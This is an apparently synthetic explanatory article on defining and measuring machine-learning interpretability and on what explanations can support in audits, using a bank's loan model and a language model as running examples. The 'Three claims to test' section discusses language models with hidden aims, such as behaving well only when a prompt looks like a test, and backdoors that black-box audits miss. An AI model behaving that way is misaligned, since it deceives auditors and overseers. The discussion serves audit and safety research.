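# Interpretability: how it is defined and measured, and what partial explanations can support in an audit

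## Models, explanations and audits: the background

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which a given audience can understand a model for a given purpose. The audience might be the engineer who trained the model, a customer whose application it rejected, or a regulator. The purpose might be to fix the model, contest a decision, or check whether a company has described its product truthfully. Researchers disagree about what such understanding requires and use competing definitions of the word.

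Many models are too large for anyone to read directly, so people who want to understand them mostly work with explanations. An explanation is a simpler description offered as an account of a model's output or inner workings, and it can be wrong. This risk is greatest in an audit, where people who cannot examine the model themselves rely on someone else's finding about it.

### Models as functions

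A trained model is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns an output *f(x)*. In a bank's loan-scoring model, for example, the input is a row of facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode. The output is a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The bank sets a threshold *t*, say 0.20, and refuses anyone whose score is above it.

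A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is also a function. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. A long answer therefore takes thousands of evaluations of *f*, and anyone who asks why the model gave that answer is asking about all of them. Many language models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

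Developers choose a general form for each function, with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure then adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data, which is past loans in the bank's case and a very large body of text in the other. In 2025 Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrowed a comparison from a co-founder, Chris Olah, saying that developers grow such systems more than they build them, because they set the conditions for growth but don't design the mechanism that emerges.

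### Why the weights do not supply a reason

For some models the weights are readable. If the bank uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then

*f(x)* = σ(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A negative weight on income means that more income lowers the estimated risk, for every applicant, whatever the other entries are.

In a neural network, an input's effect can vary from one applicant to another even though the weights stay the same. The network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and passes it through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose one neuron in a bank's network computes max(0, 2 × debts − income), in thousands of pounds. For an applicant who earns 30 and owes 10, the sum is −10, so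 the neuron's value is zero and a small rise in income doesn't change it. For an applicant who earns 30 and owes 20, the value is 10, and each extra thousand of income lowers it by one. The weight on income is −1 in both cases. The neuron's effect on the final score also depends on the next layer, which combines its value with those of the other neurons in its layer.

A network with twenty inputs, two layers of a hundred neurons each and a single output already has 12,301 weights, counting the constants, and large language models have billions. In the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, Molnar writes that one prediction can involve millions of multiplications, so no human could follow the exact path from input to output.

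Anyone who holds a model's weights can recompute every output exactly, but still lacks a description short enough to reason with. This problem is different from secrecy, although the term "black box" covers both. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are proprietary. Disclosure makes a proprietary function available but doesn't make a complicated one comprehensible. If a bank disclosed a confidential three-line scoring rule, its customers could understand it, but publishing every weight of a network would not help them understand how it works.

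### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

One response to the difficulty is to use only models that people can read. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short rule list, is meant to be understood directly from its own form. Rudin gives an example that uses three rules about age and the number of past crimes to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The rules are both the model and its explanation. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on such models, and that they often lose no significant accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. Loan applications are data of this kind, but raw text is not, and nobody has a short rule list that can do what a language model does.

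The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces once the model is finished. Some methods don't examine the model's interior. *Methods Overview* says they generally take a sample of data, alter it, collect the model's predictions on the altered data, and summarise the result. For example, an analyst might shuffle the income column among the bank's past applicants and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Analysts also commonly fit a surrogate, a simpler model meant to imitate the original, either everywhere or near one input. Feature attribution methods score each input feature for its part in an output. A language model that answers "why did you say that?" is also giving a post-hoc explanation.

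The two approaches overlap. Most readers of a logistic regression need someone to convert its coefficients into odds before they can use them, and that conversion is itself a step after the fact. A model with the right form can also be hard to read, as a list of four hundred rules would be. *Methods Overview* would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for the simplest cases, such as very short decision trees, if for any.

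Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as "With £4,000 more income this applicant would have got the loan", while a global explanation concerns the whole model, such as "Debts matter more than income". Inferring either kind from the other is unsafe. An accurate account of one refusal does not show how the model treats the next applicant. Global methods usually report averages over a data set, and an average can hide a group of applicants for whom the opposite holds.

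### Tools that look inside a network

Other methods examine the network's internals, mainly its activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way from an input to an output. Weights stay fixed after training, but activations change with each input, so activations are the natural place to look for what the network is doing with a particular application or prompt. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveys this research field. Three of its tools come up often.

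A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, to find out whether the loan network carries information about applicants' ethnicity, a researcher would collect its activations for applicants of known ethnicity and train a probe to predict ethnicity from them.

A circuit is a set of neurons in a network, and the connections between them, that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. A claim to have found a circuit is therefore a claim about the mechanism behind that behaviour.

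A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. In symbols, it approximates a vector of activations *a* as

*a* ≈ *b* + *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *s*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where each *d* is one entry in the list, each *s* is the strength of that entry for the current input, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers then try to name each entry by looking at the inputs for which its strength is high.

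Researchers looked for alternatives to studying single neurons because they believed that single neurons mix unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. That belief is now disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic evidence and that most neurons can be understood as they are. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also hold that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. They also point out a practical drawback of the alternatives, since sparse autoencoders must be trained to learn a dictionary and probes must be trained on labelled examples.

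Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand the mechanisms of neural networks in full. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially towards research that could help safety work immediately or within about eighteen months.

### What an audit is

An audit examines whether a stated claim about a system is true, for someone who will rely on the result. ICAEW's *three party relationship*, guidance from a professional body for chartered accountants, lists a responsible party, who answers for the matter under examination; a practitioner, who examines it; and users, who rely on the report. For the loan model, these could be the bank, an outside auditor, and a regulator or the applicants. Either the bank or the users may hire the auditor, who must demonstrate independence in both cases.

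ICAEW's companion page, *The five elements*, adds two conditions. At least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party, although a company's board can fill that role when management is under examination. An auditor must also be able to measure the subject matter consistently against suitable criteria. A claim that a bank's accounts follow the accounting standard easily meets this second condition, but claims about the inside of a neural network often do not.

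*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing for the most capable general-purpose AI systems as work in which a third party checks what developers claim about safety and security, and assesses whether their systems and practices meet the standards that apply. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. In a September 2026 article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit entails.

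The explanations used in an audit come from either the bank or the auditor. The bank may provide one to support its claim, having chosen the method and the cases itself. An auditor who produces one needs access to the model.

### Levels of access

The usual vocabulary comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to AI and added a category for information about how a company made and deployed the system. The table applies the paper's definitions to the two examples.

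| Access | What the auditor gets | Loan-scoring model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and outputs | Submit invented applicants and read the scores | Send prompts and read the answers |
| Grey-box | Limited internal information | See some of the activations behind a score | See the probabilities behind each token |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Retrace any score through the network | Train probes, look for circuits |
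| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, internal test results | Inspect the past loans used in training | Read the developer's own evaluations |

Gradients measure how much an output shifts when a number in the model changes slightly. Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its weights. This addresses much of a company's concern that the weights could be stolen.

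Other writers define these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box access" to mean having a deployed system's logs, prompts and records but no view of the model's internals. Brundage and colleagues count a model's chain of thought as grey-box information, whereas Lindsey treats reading it as a black-box method. Brundage and colleagues also include training data in white-box access, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that white-box access typically excludes it. The phrase "white-box access" alone is therefore ambiguous in an audit report, and it is safer to list what the auditor had access to.

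Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time to work separately, since an evaluator can be short of any of them. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

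But more access does not by itself bring understanding. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around thirty AI companies, as saying that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Chiodo recommends giving auditors access to people. Explanations are another attempt to solve this problem, by turning more numbers than anyone can read into something an auditor can check.

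### Three claims to test

Suppose the bank states that its model does not use ethnicity. This is a negative claim about the whole model, so it has to hold for every applicant. On the weakest reading, it means only that ethnicity is not among the inputs, which an auditor can check from the input list without any explanation. But other inputs may carry much of the same information. Rudin notes that most models for predicting rearrest use age and criminal history rather than race, and that both correlate with race in the available data. In lending, postcode could correlate with ethnicity in the same way. On a stronger reading, the bank denies that its network infers something close to ethnicity from the other inputs and uses it in the score. This is a claim about the model's inner workings, so explanations could provide relevant evidence. A third reading concerns only whether refusal rates differ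 between ethnic groups, which an auditor can compute from the decisions and the applicants' ethnicity. The bank and the auditor need to agree on which claim the bank is making before anyone tests it.

"This applicant was refused because of income" is a claim about a single output. One natural reading is that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been higher and everything else unchanged. If *x* is the application and *x′* the same application with more income, this counterfactual claim is that *f(x)* > *t* while *f(x′)* ≤ *t*. For example, the applicant might score 0.24 against a threshold of 0.20, and 0.19 with £4,000 more income. Two queries establish this, so black-box access is enough. But if paying off a £5,000 debt would also have brought the score down to 0.18, then debts explain the refusal just as well on this reading, and the bank has picked one reason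 out of at least two. The bank might mean instead that income contributed more to the score than any other feature did. Checking that requires a method for dividing a score among features, and there are several. The counterfactual may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but it will not satisfy a regulator who suspects that the bank chose the more respectable of two reasons.

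The third claim is that the language model has no hidden aim. A hidden aim would be a persistent tendency to steer towards some outcome that the developer has not disclosed, or does not know about, and that the model's answers do not reveal. It might be a slant towards one company's products, or a tendency to behave well only when a prompt looks like a test. Black-box testing can find a hidden aim by luck, but it cannot cover all possible prompts, and Casper and colleagues describe it as unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. White-box access lets an auditor search the activations for signs of an aim even when the answers look innocent, but finding nothing supports the claim only to the extent that the search would have detected an aim if there were one. There is also no agreed criterion for what counts as an aim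 in the activations. An auditor can make a narrower claim that is testable, such as that a probe trained on known examples of concealed aims raised no alarm in ten thousand conversations, but this tells the people relying on the audit much less than they wanted to know.

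## What interpretability means: the competing definitions

Researchers have long disagreed about how to define interpretability. Defining it by an audience and a purpose is one position, but researchers have proposed many others since 2016, and the same model can meet one definition but not another. A bank that tells a regulator "our model is interpretable" could therefore mean several different things, some much easier to achieve than others.

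Four cases, all from lending, help to separate the definitions:

- A decision tree with 10,000 nodes. About half the nodes hold a yes-or-no question, such as "Is income above £28,000?", and the rest are endpoints, or leaves, each of which carries a score.
- A linear model with 5,000 features, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.
- A full printout of the weights of the bank's neural network. The small network with 12,301 weights would fill about 25 pages at 500 numbers a page.
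- A clear but false story. The bank announces that its network "weighs income against debts and ignores everything else", when the score also depends heavily on postcode.

### Transparency and post-hoc interpretability

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) observed that papers often called models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that the word covered several distinct ideas. The paper's main distinction is between transparency, which means understanding how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which means getting useful information out of a trained model, often without learning how it works.

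Lipton describes three levels of transparency. A whole model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. (Later researchers mostly use the word for a measurable quantity, how well people predict a model's outputs from an explanation.) Decomposability concerns the model's parts and requires that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

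The large tree has about 5,000 leaves, far more than anyone can hold in mind, but if it is well balanced, a single application passes through only 12 or 13 questions. Lipton noticed this and suggested that one kind of simulatability might depend on a model's total size and another on the work needed for one prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still sorts models by Lipton's three levels, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

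The linear model's training is well understood, and each weight is meaningful if its feature is. But computing one score by hand takes 5,000 multiplications, or about fourteen hours at ten seconds each. The weights can also be misleading. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

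Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable just by being that type, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a huge linear model or tree. This is true at least for simulatability, since a network with twenty inputs and one layer of ten neurons has only 221 weights. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, replies that more inputs make every kind of model harder to understand, so size does not count against linear models in particular. Linear models, whatever their size, are also the only kind in which a given change in an input always has the same effect on the output. For example, a loan officer who could never compute the score could still say how much another £1,000 of income would change it.

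The printout fails on decomposability, because a single weight in the middle of a network has no intuitive meaning. The false story offers no transparency but looks just like a post-hoc interpretation. Lipton warns that anyone who optimises explanations to satisfy people may produce "misleading but plausible explanations", deliberately or not. He compares this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. In Lipton's scheme, people have only post-hoc interpretability, because the process by which they make a decision may differ from the one by which they later explain it.

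### Definitions that rest on understanding

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as an ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms" to a human. Doshi-Velez and Kim based this on a dictionary entry for "interpret", and they concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Their definition doesn't specify whose ability this is, which human is meant or how much that person has to understand. The printout fails because rows of weights are not understandable terms. The tree passes for single applicants because a programmer could display any path through it in plain English. Any single weight of the linear model also passes. The false story passes too, unless "explain" implies truth.

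Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness, meaning that the people who build a system cannot write down everything they want from it. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be quantified. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but a lender who wants a fair model may be unable to define fairness fully enough to build it in, and no calculation measures the gap. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanation where mistakes have no serious consequences, or where people have studied and tested a problem thoroughly. Their examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

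Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision" and credits the definition to Biran and Cotton. But *Explain To Decide* (2023) quotes Biran and Cotton as asking whether people can understand a system's operations, which is broader than understanding the cause of one decision. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, cite both Miller and Biran and Cotton for a third idea, that a user can correctly and efficiently predict a method's results. These are three separate tests, since a person can often predict a refusal without knowing its cause.

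On Miller's definition the large tree does well, because about a dozen answers account for any one refusal. The complete cause of a refusal by the linear model is a sum of 5,000 terms, which seems hard to understand, but Miller also reports that people rarely want a complete cause. They ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect one or two causes selected to explain the difference. If an applicant asks why the bank refused her and accepted her neighbour, the linear model gives a manageable answer when the two applications differ in only a few features.

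The printout does not help an observer find any cause. The false story fails because it leaves out part of the real one, although a customer who believed it would feel she had understood. Miller distinguishes justification from explanation. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it. Miller also remarks that when the aim is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes work better than the true cause. An auditor who receives explanations from the company being audited should keep that possibility in mind.

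### Definitions that require accuracy

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) explicitly require accuracy in *Interpretable machine learning*. They define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data, and they judge the result by three standards. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem.

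The false story fails these standards, however clear it is, because its descriptive accuracy is low. The printout contains no errors, but it fails on relevancy because it gives a regulator no insight. The tree and the linear model are exact descriptions of themselves, and their relevance depends on what the reader wants to know.

Predictive accuracy is less suitable as a criterion for auditing. Murdoch and colleagues want to use a model to learn about the world, and they can learn little from one that fits badly. An auditor, however, may need to understand a model because of its poor fit. Räz distinguishes these aims as understanding *with* a model and understanding *of* a model. Murdoch and colleagues partly allow for this difference, noting that descriptive accuracy can matter more when the purpose is to audit predictions for fairness.

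According to *Explain To Decide*, Gilpin and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for describing a system's workings in terms people can understand, and use "completeness" for describing them accurately. Under these definitions, an explanation can be interpretable but inaccurate.

### Interpretability and explainability

Many researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Broniatowski (2021) argues that they are distinct requirements. An interpretation tells users what an output means, given the system's purpose and their own goals. An explanation accurately describes the mechanism that produced the output, often so that someone can improve it. Broniatowski's example is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that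 the software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

In these terms, the printout is raw material for an explanation and is useful only to specialists. A path through the tree and a list of the linear model's largest terms for one applicant are both explanations, but neither tells the applicant what to do next. The false story is not an explanation, because it is inaccurate, but it might still work as an interpretation if it led the applicant to a sensible decision, such as paying off a debt before applying again. However, Broniatowski reports that American rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require a lender to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

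Three other works distinguish interpretability from explainability differently: a survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*; a paper by the philosopher Chalmers (2025), *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*; and a review for physicists by Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. The table compares them with Miller, Broniatowski and Rudin, whose definitions Broniatowski quotes.

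| Writer | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | How well an observer can understand the cause of a decision | The same thing |
| Rudin | The model's own form makes it useful to someone or respects knowledge of the field | A second model accounts for a black box |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | How far a model makes sense to an observer | What a model does to clarify its workings |
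| Broniatowski | What an output means for the user | How the output came about |
| Chalmers | Explanation for theorists, often technical | Explanation for ordinary people |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Understanding a model's structure | Connecting that structure to knowledge of the field |

Broniatowski and Chalmers use "explainability" and "interpretability" in nearly opposite senses. For Broniatowski, explanations suit engineers and interpretations suit the people who must act on an output, while for Chalmers, explainability serves the public and interpretability serves researchers. A company could meet a requirement for "explainability" in Chalmers's sense by giving each customer a plain sentence, but in Broniatowski's sense it would still have to explain the mechanism. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are inconsistent in their own usage, calling interpretability a passive characteristic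 of a model and then, in a list of terms, defining it as an ability to explain. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, treats interpretability as a characteristic of explanations rather than models.

Gambhir and colleagues treat explainability as a second step after interpretability. Newton's law of gravity is interpretable whatever value its constant takes, because anyone can read its form, and it is explainable because physicists can connect its terms to what they know. If researchers can inspect the patterns an image network has learned but can't relate them to any physics, the network is interpretable but not explainable. The same may be true of a short equation fitted to data if nobody knows a mechanism behind it, so brevity is a poor guide to understanding. The large tree and the linear model are interpretable in this sense as far as people can work through them,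 and explainable only where their questions and weights match something lenders know about default. The printout is not interpretable, because nobody can read a structure off it. The false story is based on knowledge of lending, where income and debts do matter, but it was made without finding out what the network computes.

### Interpretability as agreement between model and user

Barbiero and colleagues complain that existing definitions give no guidance on how to build an interpretable model, and they propose a formal one, which they call inference equivariance. Let *m* be the model, let *h* be the user's own way of reaching a conclusion, and let *τ* be a translation from the model's numbers into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input *x*,

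*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)).

The left side runs the model and translates its output, while the right side translates the input and lets the user draw the conclusion. In the paper's example, a model labels pictures of the digits 0 and 1 as even or odd, using two features that translate as "is a one" and "is red". For a picture with features (0, 0), the model returns 1, which translates as "even". A person told "not a one, not red" also concludes "even", so the two sides agree.

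If they agree for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable, so interpretability is a matter of degree. Checking every input is rarely possible. A picture of a hundred black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible forms, about 10³⁰. (Barbiero and colleagues say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but that number is nearer 10⁸⁰.) Barbiero and colleagues propose making the model work through a small set of concepts that keep the information relevant to the task. Ten yes-or-no concepts would need only 1,024 checks. But this leaves the step from pixels to concepts unchecked, and an auditor would want to know whether the concept labelled "red" tracks redness.

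The definition has some odd consequences for the four cases. A patient clerk with a calculator could follow the tree, the linear model or the printout and always reach the model's answer, so all three would be fully interpretable to that clerk. Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, but add that this does not make it easy for every user to understand. A customer who believed the false story would predict wrongly wherever postcode changes the result, so the story does not meet the definition for those applicants. But a story that predicted every output correctly would meet it even if it misdescribed the mechanism.

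### Interpretability as knowledge of beliefs and goals

Chalmers instead aims for propositional interpretability, which means describing a system by its propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting that something is the case. A list of active concepts is not enough for this, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the proposition is known, the attitude may not be, because a system could represent the frequent refusal of loans to some group as a fact about the world or as a goal. An auditor looking for a hidden aim in a language model needs to know which it is.

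Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he defines attitudes so broadly that even a thermostat has a goal, its target temperature.

This definition is demanding. Chalmers recalls a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, which is to work out what an imaginary man named Karl believes, desires and means, given every physical fact about him. A printout of the weights supplies the physical facts about a network, but its attitudes would still have to be worked out from them. The definition fits the lending tree and the linear model poorly, since each produces a probability but has few other attitudes to report. An auditor would learn nothing about the network's goals from the false story, even if it were true, because it only describes which inputs the network uses.

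### Krishnan's objection

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that the search for interpretability rests on an unclear concept and is often unnecessary. Krishnan first claims that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing the paper, gives the reasons. Defining "interpretable" as "understandable" doesn't help, because "understandable" is unclear in the same way. It is also unclear what people should understand: the prediction, the workings that produced it, or the grounds that would justify it. The path of activity through a network causes its output, but describing that path doesn't justify the output, just as describing someone's firing neurons doesn't justify their opinion.

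Lipton had made a similar diagnosis and responded by dividing up the concept. Räz does the same in more detail. Räz examines four kinds of model, including linear models and decision trees, and finds that interpretability takes a different form in each but can be clearly described for each. This is a good answer to the charge of vagueness, although it implies that the word does not refer to a single property.

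Krishnan next infers that, without an adequate account of interpretability, nobody can judge whether a technical property of a model captures it. That seems too strong once someone names a task. Without a general theory of interpretability, researchers could still run an experiment to test whether loan officers predict the decisions of a model with ten features better than those of a model with 5,000.

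Krishnan's remaining premises would hold even if the concept were clear. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and Krishnan argues that they can often get it without anything resembling an interpretation. Making interpretability the goal then mistakes one possible solution for the problem and hides the others. *EIS II*, an essay that takes an engineer's view of interpretability, quotes Krishnan on this point with approval and warns against judging different kinds of solution by different standards.

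The loan model partly supports Krishnan, since an auditor can compare refusal rates between ethnic groups without an explanation of the model. Other dangers are hard to test for because nobody has thought of them, which is an example of the incompleteness that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. In the hospital records, these patients died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. Testing the model on more records of this kind would have confirmed the pattern, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given patients with asthma less of the care that protected them. Someone able to read the model could notice the rule without having planned a test for it.

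Krishnan's argument is also weaker when the audited claim is about the mechanism itself, as when the bank denies that its network infers ethnicity from other inputs. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability, and the advice to state the purpose first is sound whether or not the audited claim is about the mechanism.

### Interpretable to whom, and for what

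One way to define interpretability precisely is to specify who needs to understand the model and for what purpose. The argument for this is that people bring different knowledge to the same model, so understanding depends on the person. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) defines explainability as reasoning applied to transparent insights into a system, in light of a person's background knowledge and situation. For example, someone who knows that a switch turns on a bulb can use it, but needs to know about circuits to apply that knowledge elsewhere. On this view, a reader may not understand a model even when given a fully transparent diagram of it.

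People also want different things from the same model. In a genomics example from Murdoch and colleagues, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each need a different interpretation. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it could undermine the aims of making sure that a model generalises and helping clinicians to decide well with it. If both knowledge and needs vary, calling a model interpretable without saying for whom leaves the claim incomplete. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accordingly open their definition of explainable AI with "Given an audience".

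One objection is that some models seem opaque to everybody. Rudin's category of functions too complicated for any human to understand does not depend on the audience. Sokol and Flach reply that such models, like everything else, lie on a continuous spectrum of understanding. The reply is fair, but it helps little if no available audience understands much of the model.

A relative notion of interpretability can exclude models when a claim names its audience. A clerk with a calculator and enough time can follow any model, but "interpretable to a loan officer with ten minutes" rules out the printout and most uses of the linear model.

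A more serious worry is that if the test is whether the audience is satisfied, a persuasive falsehood counts as a success. Räz guards against this by requiring more than a sense of understanding. People must be able to teach and learn an understanding of a model, and check it in one another, for instance by asking what would happen if an input changed. Murdoch and colleagues add that the interpretations for different audiences should be consistent. Audiences differ in which truths they need and in what form, so a bank may tell a customer less than it tells a regulator, but the two accounts may not conflict.

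In an audit, whoever decides who must be able to understand the model also determines how hard the test of interpretability is. A bank would have an incentive to choose its customers, because they ask few questions. The people who will rely on the audit have a better claim to decide who must be able to understand the model and what they must be able to do with that understanding.

### What a usable definition must specify

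An auditor can test a claim of interpretability only if it specifies the model, the audience, the purpose and the conditions under which it would be true. The claim should identify the model version and specify whether it covers one output or all of them. It should also specify whether the audience is meant to understand the function from inputs to outputs, which Räz calls functional interpretability, or the model's internal workings. It should describe the audience's training, tools and available time. The purpose is best stated as something the audience will be able to do, such as finding the change that would reverse a refusal.

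The condition of truth sets what an explanation must get right, and how closely. It cannot require perfection, since every explanation leaves something out. Zerilli thinks researchers are broadly right to put understandable explanations ahead of complete ones. A reasonable limit is that a simplification must not change the answer to the audience's question. Rounding a weight of 0.3127 to 0.3 will rarely change the answer, but leaving out postcode will if the question is about discrimination.

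Once these four things are fixed, each case has a definite answer. The 10,000-node tree is interpretable to a loan officer who wants to trace one refusal, and to a regulator with a computer who wants to list every node that tests postcode. It is not interpretable to anyone who wants to predict its general behaviour by reading it. The linear model is useful to an applicant who wants to know what effect more income would have, but it is of little use to someone who wants the main reason for a score made up of thousands of small terms. Even the printout is useful to an engineer, who can compare it with the deployed system to confirm that the bank is running the model the auditor examined. The false story is no use to anyone who needs to know whether postcode matters, and none of them could tell from the story alone that it is false.

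## Measuring interpretability: proxies, human tests and automated scores

Once a bank has specified who should understand its model and for what purpose, an auditor still needs a way to measure whether those people do. In *Measuring Interpretability*, Goel and Weber (2026) systematically reviewed the proposed measures and found no consensus on any of them. All of the measures quantify something associated with interpretability instead of measuring it directly.

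Interpretability may have to be measured indirectly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, treat it as a latent human property. Researchers can change things that might affect it, such as the number of features in a model, and observe what people then manage to do, but they cannot measure it directly from the model. The same change might also help people with one task and hinder them with another.

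### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, a regulator might plant a known fault in a loan model and see whether its own examiners find the fault more often when they have the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using explanations written by people as a baseline. If an experienced underwriter's notes help the examiners more than the software's explanations do, the software's explanations could be improved. Such experiments are slow and expensive because they take experts' time.

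Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task, so researchers can recruit many laypeople cheaply. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also receive the output and work out what change to the input would alter that output.

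Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal property of the model as a proxy for understanding, without testing people. Examples include the depth of a decision tree, the number of rules in a list, and the sparsity of a linear model (how few non-zero weights it has). A program can compute these in seconds. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model in question. They also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

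### When a proxy can stand in for understanding

A proxy for interpretability is useful to an auditor only if the intended audience performs the intended task better when the proxy's value is better. Someone must have tested that relationship, and tests on lists of three to ten rules would provide little evidence about a list of four hundred.

Proxies also work poorly for comparing different kinds of model. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes, which are stored examples that the model matches new cases against. A model with five features and a model with five prototypes have the same count, but the count does not predict which one a loan officer would follow more easily.

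The relationship between a proxy and interpretability must also hold when people try to improve the proxy's score. For example, a bank could cut its rule list from twelve rules to two by introducing a "stability index", which a neural network computes from the applicant's other details. The list would score better on length, but the model would be harder to understand.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest using data to find good proxies. Researchers would fill a large table in which each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each cell records how well people did the task with that method. Statistical analysis could then identify the factors that matter, which might include the time available or the user's expertise. Filling the table would be expensive because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

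### Clear models and unnoticed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested two popular proxies, a small number of features and visible weights. The version published in 2021 reports four experiments with 3,800 laypeople recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some participants saw its weights. The researchers constrained the models to give the same predictions for all but one of the apartments, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the model's presentation.

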